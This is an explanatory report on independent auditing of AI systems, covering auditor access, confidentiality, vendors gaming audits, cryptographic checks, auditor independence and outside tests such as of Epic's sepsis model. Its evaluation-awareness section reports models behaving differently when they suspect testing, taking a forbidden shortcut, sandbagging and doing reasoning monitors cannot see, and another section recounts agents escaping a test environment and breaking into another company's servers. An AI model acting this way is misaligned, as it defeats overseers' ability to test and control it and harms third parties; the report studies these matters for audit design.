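These percentages come from many runs, but they cover only 14 behaviours and one underlying model. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms. "Black-box" here also includes things an ordinary customer can't do. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) counts having a model continue a half-written user message as a black-box method, but describes it as non-standard access.

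Two auditors with the same access to a model can get different results if they have read different background material. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, gave automated auditors transcripts of the target model's performance on a related benchmark. In one pairing of auditor and target, the average score for reward hacking rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. Providing only the benchmark's abstract produced most of this increase. In another pairing, supplying an unrelated piece of software to make the test more realistic lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. An audit report should therefore list the auditor's background material as well as its access to the model.

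### What has changed since 2024

When Casper and colleagues argued against black-box audits, the publicly known outside audits of leading models had used black-box access and limited documentation. By December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, a few evaluators had seen reasoning text and internal documents, but most still had the same access as ordinary users. Grey-box and white-box access remained very limited.

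The EU has since published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access that they believe match the code's wording. The lowest combines black-box access with minimal information and might suit a minor update. The middle level adds grey-box access and substantial information, for models much more capable than earlier ones. The highest adds white-box access and comprehensive information, for the largest jumps in capability or when the release decision depends on the evaluation's result.

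The planted-behaviour experiments have also made the argument more specific. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that tools for interpreting a model's internals were imperfect, and Sheshadri and colleagues found them less useful in their tests than better ways of questioning the model. The evidence for fine-tuning is stronger, since it exposed a sandbagging model that other methods had missed. None of these experiments tested whether training records or interviews help auditors, but querying a model cannot replace them for checking claims about what a company did.

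### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for rating how much confidence to place in an audit of a leading AI company. A higher level requires more access for the auditor and leaves less to be taken on trust. The dates in the table are the paper's estimates from January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What it still takes on trust | When feasible |
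|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks or months; black-box access to several versions of a system, with reasoning text and output scores; control of safety filters; some internal information | Most of what the company says, including that it has disclosed all relevant systems | Already |
| 2: moderate | Months; grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; decision records; interviews across departments | That the parts it didn't sample resemble those it did, and that the company isn't actively deceiving it | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
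| 3: high | Several years; white-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; hardware tests; unannounced inspections | That nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks or found a flaw in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

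A level 1 auditor might report that in three weeks it found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 2 auditor might report that it reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rules. The second statement is about the company's conduct, which matters because a company may run riskier models internally than the one it submits for audit.

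Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all developers of the most capable general-purpose AI because it is achievable and gives more evidence than self-assessment. They count the evaluation group METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at this level. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They suggest that "leading" could, for example, describe a developer that within the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best. If risk grows with capability, an undetected problem at one of these companies could do the most harm, and a level 1 audit provides little evidence about a company beyond the system examined.

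The paper doesn't recommend levels 3 and 4 yet, because much of the necessary technology doesn't exist. Cost also matters. The paper estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Several of the people who wrote it work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could benefit from greater demand for audits. But the column on trust is useful even to a reader who rejects the recommendations, because it lists what could still be false after a favourable audit.

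### The dispute over confidentiality

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, agrees that outside assessments can build confidence in safety claims. But its report on them recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary". One reason is to protect trade secrets, above all training data and model weights (the parameters needed to run a copy of the model). Another is that a detailed description of a safeguard could help someone defeat it. The forum therefore wants assessors to prove that they can protect sensitive information before they receive any.

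Its third argument is that repeating a company's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and an exact repeat may be impossible without revealing confidential techniques. The forum suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. This is sensible when resources are limited, but an auditor who repeats only the tests the company chose won't find what those tests left out.

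Advocates of deeper access concede many of these risks. Charnock and colleagues note that output probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's size and design, and that an evaluator who works for several companies might carry know-how from one to another. Brundage and colleagues add that privacy law restricts access to some datasets and that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

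Casper and colleagues' main reply is that other industries already let outsiders examine secrets. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. Auditors can work at the vendor's offices, on the vendor's computers and under a confidentiality agreement, so that no files leave the building. Casper and colleagues also argue that a company's own employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

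Vendors can also restrict who sees what. In company mergers, a "clean team" examines confidential information but takes no part in decisions where that information would create a conflict of interest. An AI company could similarly divide its secrets among several auditors so that none of them sees everything. But a problem may become visible only when someone combines what the auditors found, so a lead auditor would still need a view of the whole.

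A third solution is a secure computing environment, where the vendor keeps the model on its own servers and the auditor sends in programs that examine the model's internals and return only the results. The auditor could first develop these programs on a mock version of the model. Casper and colleagues warn that some results that look harmless could be enough to reconstruct a model's parameters, so how to design these systems remains an open research problem. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried an arrangement that protects both the model and the auditor's tests, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

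On-site review and restricted teams are available now, so secrecy is a weak reason to refuse all access beyond black-box queries. These measures strengthen the objection about cost, since someone has to screen the auditors and supervise their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms, to shorten negotiations, and a single contact person at each company.

The forum's principle also leaves open who decides what is "necessary". If the vendor decides alone, it can withhold the records that would embarrass it. Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to settle such disputes quickly. They argue that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as auditors in other fields already do. A buyer reading an audit report can ask what the auditor requested but did not receive.

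## Can a vendor or a model behave differently when it is tested?

An auditor with generous access can still examine something unrepresentative. A vendor can pick the tests or model version that give the best score, or show the auditor a different system from the one it sells. Even if the vendor is honest, the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Fixing one of these problems may not help with the others.

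### Picking a favourable model or test

Developers usually train many versions of a model before they choose one to sell. Several versions may be equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. A conscientious vendor can use this to choose the fairest version without losing accuracy. But because every measured fairness score depends partly on chance, any vendor can also choose a version that only looks fair.

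Suppose a vendor has ten versions of a hiring tool, each of which would select 30% of men and 22.5% of women in the long run. The true impact ratio is 0.75, so every version should fail the four-fifths rule. If the vendor tests one version on 500 men and 500 women, it has about a 27% chance of measuring a ratio of at least 0.8 and passing. If it tests all ten, each on a new sample, the chance that at least one passes is about 96%. The vendor can then truthfully report that result, but the version that passed still has only about a 27% chance of passing again.

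Black, Gillis and Hall called this kind of manipulation "D-hacking". *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) reports their point that improvements in fairness may not carry over to new data. A rule that made companies report improvements on their training data could therefore produce faulty results. The simplest defence is to retest the chosen version on people whose data was not used to choose it.

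A vendor can also choose the test instead of changing the model. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes two ways to do this. The vendor can change which attributes, such as sex or race, the analysis includes, or it can pick a definition of fairness that the system meets. The COMPAS dispute shows how much the result can depend on the definition, since the vendor and its critics each had one that supported their position. *Fairness Hacking* does not accuse either side of choosing its definition dishonestly.

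In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of model can change decisions. They fitted more than 2,000 models to each of four public datasets and kept those whose Brier score was at most 1% worse than that of a model chosen in good faith. For 38% of COMPAS defendants and 13% of home-equity credit applicants, at least one of the remaining models reversed the decision. When the models also had to pass other checks, including one on the impact ratio, the figures fell to 23% and 9%. A vendor couldn't reverse all these decisions at once, because reversing different people's decisions may require different models.

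Averages can shift too. Chou and colleagues estimated what fraction of the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California was due to climate change. The good-faith model gave an estimate of 0.32, but models of nearly equal accuracy gave estimates ranging from −0.11 to 0.48.

Whether an auditor could detect such choices depends on its access. Chou and colleagues distinguish choosing selectively among models from directly editing a finished model's parameters.

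| What the auditor receives | Direct edits | Selective choice |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Not detected | Not detected |
| The above, plus black-box access | Not detected | Not detected |
| The above, plus training data and code | Detected | Not detected |
| The above, plus a plan registered in advance | Detected | Detected |

These entries come from reasoning about what each kind of access could reveal, not from trials with auditors. Training data and code don't expose selective choice, because running that code on that data does produce the chosen model. To detect it, the auditor would have to know about the models the vendor discarded. If the vendor registers a plan in advance, stating which models it will try and how it will choose among them, the auditor can compare the final model with that plan.

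Registering a plan takes little work for a single analysis, such as expert evidence in a court case. Registration is less suitable for a product that the vendor updates every few weeks, so Chou and colleagues recommend that vendors keep dated versions of such products. A person who disputes a decision can then have that decision checked against the version that made it. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, and found none that required registration in advance.

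### Showing the auditor a different system

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download and advertised a score that put it second on LMArena. On this public leaderboard, people compare two anonymous chatbot replies and vote for the better one. But Meta had entered an unreleased "experimental" version tuned for conversation. When LMArena added the released version, it ranked 32nd.

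Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants, and it denied a separate rumour that it had trained its models on test questions. A careful reader could have learned from Meta's announcement that the score belonged to an experimental chat version. LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised, and it updated its policies. The score was accurate for the version people had voted on, but it was poor evidence about the one developers could use.

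A vendor can also change what an investigator sees by reacting to the investigator's questions. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report on Meta's Ad Library, a public, searchable database of advertisements. Reuters reported that Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads it found. This removed some scams, but it also made the regulators' searches a poor guide to how many remained.

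### What a vendor can hide when it knows the questions

Suppose an auditor sends a hiring tool 400 applications, 200 from men and 200 from women, and passes the tool if their selection rates differ by at most ten percentage points. The tool would select 60 men (30%) and 38 women (19%), a gap of 11 points, so it should fail. But if the vendor knows which applications come from the auditor, it can select two more of the women, which raises their rate to 20% and lets the tool pass.

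Godinot and colleagues prove that the minimum number of answers that must be changed to hide the excess gap is that gap multiplied by the size of the smaller group, here 0.01 × 200 = 2. If only 40 of the 400 applicants were women, one changed answer could hide the same excess. An auditor who sees just the answers can therefore conclude only that the tool, or someone at the vendor, gave them for those applications. To conclude anything about real applicants, the auditor has to assume that the vendor treats them the same way.

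*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies a vendor that answers an auditor's queries honestly but may replace its model after the audit, provided the new model would give the same answers to those queries. An audit is "manipulation-proof" if all models that would give those answers have nearly the same fairness gap, so that replacing the model can barely change the gap.

Whether such an audit is practical depends on how flexible the model is. If a hiring tool only compares years of experience with a cutoff, an auditor who sees it accept someone with five years and reject someone with four can predict its decision on almost everyone else. A large model could match all 400 answers the auditor has and still treat other applicants in many different ways. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), an earlier paper led by Godinot, finds that a vendor with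 such a model can always game a black-box audit without losing much accuracy. Chou and colleagues similarly found that, with a sufficiently flexible model, they could reverse the decision about one person without changing any other prediction used to score the model.

An auditor can reduce the vendor's advantage by knowing something the vendor doesn't. Bourrée and colleagues' *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) formalises this knowledge as a "prior", the set of models the auditor could reasonably expect given what it knows about the task. For example, an auditor with its own records of similar hiring decisions could judge whether the vendor's answers look like those of any plausible tool. The vendor must not know the exact prior, or it could choose false answers that fit. The prior must also be correct, or an honest vendor with an unusual model will appear to be cheating.

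Check questions are applications for which the auditor already knows the tool's real answer, perhaps because it submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer. In the example, the vendor changed two of 400 answers, so each check question has a 0.5% chance of exposing it. Five check questions give the auditor a 2.5% chance of catching the vendor, and 50 give it a 22% chance, provided the vendor can't recognise them.

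Godinot and colleagues improve these odds by hiding the audit in a larger set of questions. The vendor first records its answers to, say, 2,000 applications. The auditor then reads 400 of them through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading database entries without revealing which ones. Because the vendor cannot tell which answers the auditor reads, it would have to change about 76 of the 2,000, instead of two of the 400, to have a 95% chance of passing. The chance that 50 check questions expose the vendor then rises from 22% to about 86%.

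In Godinot and colleagues' calculations for real datasets, the method often roughly doubled the chance of detection. But the chance stayed very small for one dataset where the smallest group was about 8% of the candidates. The method also doesn't remove sampling error. In the invented example, a vendor that had an 11-point gap and changed nothing would still pass about 40% of the time, because 400 applications are too few to distinguish a gap of 11 points from one of 10.

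Retrieval takes about a thousandth of a second for a small database and under four seconds for an eight-gigabyte one. Agreeing on a representative set of applications and having the vendor process them all takes more work. With the right version of the method, the auditor can also verify that the vendor did not change its recorded answers during the audit. But the vendor could have prepared all 2,000 answers with a model other than the one it sells, so the auditor still needs to send check questions from an ordinary customer account.

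### When the model recognises the test

None of these methods helps if the vendor is honest but the model can tell a test from real work. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A model might write "this looks like a test" in its reasoning, or researchers might find signs of this recognition only in its internal activity.

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results on 2 December 2026 showing that in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for evaluation awareness.

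Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is lower, at 43%, because it counts only transcripts in which awareness of a test was connected to a specific choice the model made. The 96% figure includes runs in which the model raised the possibility of a test and then carried on as before. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by the blogger cheema, quotes the 43% figure from the company's November system card. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internals reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness was connected to a choice. The share of transcripts with such a score was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

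Neither percentage shows how differently the model behaves in use, and cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of that difference. Suppose, for example, that a model gives harmful help on 1% of dangerous requests when it suspects a test and on 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs but only 10% of real conversations, the rate of harmful help will be about 1.2% in testing and 4.6% in use. More tests would only narrow the confidence interval around 1.2%. If suspicion didn't change the model's behaviour, the two rates would match even if it suspected every test.

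*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), by OpenAI researchers, directly compares how AI agents behave in tests and in real use. It looks at long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable real situations. People usually fear the opposite, that models will behave well only while they are being tested.

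Hsu and Arnesen also changed what they told the models. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. The correct and incorrect objectives shifted the success rate in opposite directions. A model that guesses the objective wrongly may therefore fail a test even though it would handle the same situation well in real life. These are a company's findings about agents in one type of situation, so they can't show that other safety tests also underestimate how well models behave.

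Other evidence suggests that models can behave better when they are tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the independent researcher peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one task with a wording chosen because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier tests. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, which may be why it had more effect than OpenAI's plain statement.

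*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) says that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as its developers intend. This awareness can also prevent an assessor from reaching a conclusion. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a forum post, says that Apollo Research gave strong awareness as a reason why it couldn't properly assess Claude Opus 4.6. Disclosing this was more useful to readers than a pass based on tests the assessor didn't trust.

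If a model doesn't mention that it is being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people follow what a model is doing are weakening, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than they expected. For example, 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote down no working when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take up to about six minutes. A model that can do this much without writing it down could also recognise a test without mentioning it.

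### What the remedies prove and cost

In an unannounced test, the auditor buys access and sends questions as an ordinary customer, without identifying itself. The result shows how the service treated an ordinary account on those days. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful help on 20 of 1,000 dangerous requests in an announced audit, and on 40 of the same 1,000 when the auditor sends them anonymously. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the cause could be a substituted model, a change in the filters, or an ordinary update between the two tests. Outside checks of which model the service is running can narrow down the cause.

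Unannounced testing costs little beyond subscriptions and staff time, although usage limits and terms of service can restrict it. It is harder when the vendor installs the tool only for large customers, because the auditor then needs a customer's help. It also does little to stop a model from recognising tests by their content, because an artificial scenario looks just as artificial when it comes from an ordinary account.

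Realistic test cases deal with that problem more directly. A tester can build them from real tasks, with personal details removed, and compare the model's decisions in the tests with its decisions in similar situations in use. Close agreement supports the claim that test results carry over to those kinds of task. The main difficulties are getting access to private usage data and doing the work of matching cases. Some situations, such as a serious request for help with a chemical weapon, have no safe or common real-life equivalent, so testers can't make the comparison where a failure would do the most harm. They can still vary the cues that suggest a test, as Hsu and Arnesen did, and report how much the results change.

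Cryptographic proofs can stop a vendor from secretly giving auditors and customers different models. In a typical design, the vendor publishes a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. With each answer, the vendor supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced that answer from that input. The proof reveals nothing else about the model. If customers receive proofs tied to the same commitment as the auditor's, they know that they have the same model. The vendor has to cooperate, and Godinot and colleagues warn that the proofs may need a lot of extra computing, a serious drawback for a large model that answers millions of people.

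Related techniques prove that a model came from a particular training run, which can expose direct edits to its parameters. But Chou and colleagues point out that the vendor supplies the training data and the record of the run, so it could still produce a valid proof after carefully choosing the dataset, or after doing many honest runs and selecting one.

Attested hardware offers a similar guarantee with less computation. A chip with a protected area calculates a fingerprint of the software loaded there and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The auditor can compare this fingerprint with that of the version it tested. But the auditor has to trust that the manufacturer designed the chip well and that nobody has tampered with it, rather than relying on mathematics alone. The vendor also has to run its service on machines with such chips, and customers have to check the signatures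 themselves if they want to know that their own requests go to those machines.

Proofs and attested hardware can show which program ran, but not whether it behaves the same way in and out of tests. They also cover only the components the vendor includes. If the fingerprint leaves out the filters or the standing instructions, the vendor can change those without changing the fingerprint. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest of Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels.

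A buyer of an ordinary hiring tool can use a much simpler method. It can specify the audited version in the contract, then rerun a few hundred of the audit's job applications through its own account after delivery.

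## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

To catch a deceptive vendor, an auditor must be willing to look for deception. In many industries, the company under examination chooses the auditor, pays it and receives its report, so an auditor that reports bad news may lose a client.

Suppose an audit firm expects $200,000 in profit from a vendor over the next few years, and an unfavourable report would raise the chance of losing that client by 50 percentage points. An unfavourable report would then cost the firm $100,000 on average. If an inspector rechecked 20% of audits and always caught false reports, the penalty for a false report would have to exceed $500,000 to outweigh that loss. If the vendor could neither choose nor drop its auditor, an honest report would not cost the firm any of this profit, so a much smaller penalty would be enough.

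Auditors may not notice the pressure. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological research suggesting that people who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't remain impartial. It also cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

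### Scope, publication and advice

A vendor can also influence an audit by agreeing a narrow scope that excludes the riskiest part of the product, without asking anyone to falsify results. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake the limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai also questions the objectivity of a firm that reviews controls it helped to design, since it would have to criticise its own advice. Desai's examples are hypothetical, and Desai heads Schellman, which sells AI audits.

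A vendor that controls publication can mislead readers even when every audit report is accurate. The invented hiring tool with a true impact ratio of 0.75 had about a 27% chance of passing a test it should fail. If its vendor commissioned three such audits, each on new applicants, the chance of at least one pass would be about 61%, and the vendor could publish only a passing audit. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers usually give outsiders non-public access through individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. They also report that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

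In *Going pro?*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) use "third party" only for reviewers who have no contract with the organisation they examine. They call one who does have a contract, like an auditor the vendor hires, a second party. They add that people sometimes describe both kinds of work as an "independent audit", so a buyer can't tell from that label alone who paid.

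### An experiment with polluters

The best evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from factories. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private firm to audit them every year. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

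Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. The prices also suggested this. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Some people said a plant could get a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. At that price, the auditor was probably not taking all the measurements.

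The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half the plants to new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
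| Rechecks that auditors knew about | None | 20% of readings, at random |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

Staff from independent engineering colleges did the rechecks, or "backchecks". They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Near the end of the second year they also rechecked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning those plants' auditors.

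Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would look less suspicious than a perfect result. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

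Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). The dirtiest plants improved most. Accurate reports also put them at the greatest risk, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would attract clients even with rechecks. And a randomly assigned auditor can't do the work if the fee doesn't cover it. Separate, non-randomized evidence suggests that the accuracy payments helped on their own.

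The researchers also raised the money for the pool themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether an industry would accept a levy to pay for its own audits. The experiment lasted only two years, which may have been too short for plants and auditors to find ways around the new rules.

### What carries over to AI

AI auditors have the same incentive to be lenient, since an AI vendor can drop a strict auditor as easily as a textile plant could. A low fee may also be a sign of a weak AI audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit of a leading AI developer costs at least $300,000, and readers could compare the fee with that figure if it were published.

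Rechecks would work well for some AI audits. A second firm could recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratio from the same applicant records, and any difference beyond rounding would need an explanation. Chatbot safety is harder to recheck because honest auditors can disagree, as Wan and colleagues' automated graders did about the same replies. If auditors earned more for matching the recheck, as they did in Gujarat, they would have a reason to pick the grader they expected the inspector to use, whether or not it was better. An inspector could avoid this by checking only whether the auditor ran the tests it described and whether repeating them with the same grader gives a similar rate.

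Gujarat also had legal limits on pollutants and a regulator that could fine a plant or have its electricity cut off. Many claims about whether an AI system is trustworthy have no agreed limit to check against, and often nobody has the power to act on a bad result. More honest audits would still inform buyers in those cases, but vendors would have less reason to improve their systems.

Random assignment requires many interchangeable auditors. In the experiment's first year, 42 firms were doing broadly the same measurements. Audits of hiring tools under a fixed formula could be assigned randomly too. But only a few organisations can examine the most capable models, and one chosen at random might lack the right expertise or already work for a competitor. Independent auditors can also be fooled. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance under both sets of rules, so a plant could run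 its filters properly just for that day, much as a vendor can prepare for an announced test.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company can affect an audit through its own staff as well as through fees. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit evaluation group, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's premises. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. OpenAI could therefore remove material from the public report, but readers at least know how important the investigators considered the removals.

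About a month after METR published the report, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

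OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three researchers, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in. In a public statement reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company denied that the dismissals concerned "safety concerns or speaking out". It has not disclosed the specific violations.

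The three researchers give a different account, and each was told or inferred a different reason for being dismissed. Korbak says that OpenAI verbally cited the way Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang says that the company cited access to an executive's email, which it had granted for recruiting and which Wang had asked the IT department to remove. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

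In a joint letter of 8 October, the three denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking to a news site concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They worried that the company might use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or greatly reducing outside auditors' access, and that colleagues were now afraid to speak up.

The public evidence can't show which account is right. OpenAI has published no details that an outsider could check, and the researchers have an interest in how people see their dismissal. A company also has to be able to discipline employees who mishandle secrets, whether or not they work with auditors. But auditors depend on employees to explain records and point out what is missing, and employees may become more cautious even if OpenAI's account is correct. Written rules on what staff may tell an auditor, agreed before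 the audit starts, would make such a dispute easier to judge.

### Proposals for greater independence

The simplest proposal is disclosure. Brundage and colleagues want to require auditors to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they examine, and Desai wants them to do so before work begins. Readers could then be more cautious about a favourable report from an auditor that earns half its income from the vendor. Disclosure doesn't remove the auditor's reason to be lenient, though, so Brundage and colleagues also propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. If those terms made vendors disclose every audit they commissioned, a vendor that failed two audits out of three could no longer hide the failures.

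Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods, during which people can't move between AI companies and auditing firms. Without them, an auditor might go easy on a possible future employer, or review work they did in their last job. But cooling-off periods also shrink the pool of experts in a field that already needs more of them.

Changing who pays would deal with the incentive more directly. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The Gujarat pool is one possible model, but someone has to fund it and someone has to choose the auditors. If vendors fund it through a levy, they must have no say in who gets the money. Insurers could pay instead, and have good reason to want accurate results, but mainly about the failures their policies cover.

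Other proposals concern the auditors' competence. Groves and colleagues use "accreditation" to mean an official body's assessment of an auditing organisation, and "certification" to mean recognition of an individual's skills. The 15 professionals and experts they interviewed, who worked in AI assurance and related fields, supported both ideas but disagreed about who should run them. Groves and colleagues concluded that neither is a "silver bullet". Gujarat's auditors were already certified when they filed the false reports, which supports that caution. Desai also favours accreditation where appropriate. Schellman already sells accredited services, so it could gain customers from such a rule. But Desai's more basic complaint is easy to check. The White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies calls for outside assessments without defining independence.

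Another option is to place outside assessors inside AI companies. OpenAI promised to do this, and the three former employees urged it to keep that promise. Assessors who work at a company every day would see more than visitors, but they might come to share the company's point of view. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* lists this option among several current proposals, including independent organisations that certify models and a government body that approves systems before release. CDT warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". For example, a vendor could use a lenient auditor's certificate to defend itself against people its product had harmed.

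Brundage and colleagues' most ambitious proposal is an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the non-profit board that a 2002 law set up to oversee the auditors of US public companies. That board decides who may audit, and it investigates and fines auditors. The AI version would write standards for the government to approve, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could also repeat a random share of each auditor's tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. To do that, its staff would need the same access to the vendor's systems as the auditor had, so AI companies would have to trust one more organisation with their secrets.

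## What have independent tests found that vendors' own tests did not?

Independent testing takes money and access, so its value depends on whether it finds things the vendor missed or left out. Outsiders have published detailed results on a sepsis alert, face recognition software, and a group of AI agents that broke into another company's servers.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a new risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic reported that the model's area under the curve (AUC), a measure of accuracy, was 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

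Researchers at the University of Michigan published the best-known outside test in 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They measured an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's model across 38,455 hospitalisations. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

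Most of the gap seems to come from how Epic determined which patients had sepsis and when it began. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports that Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, traced the gap to Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Because antibiotics were one of the model's inputs, it could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected an infection. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores the model produced after a clinician had acted.

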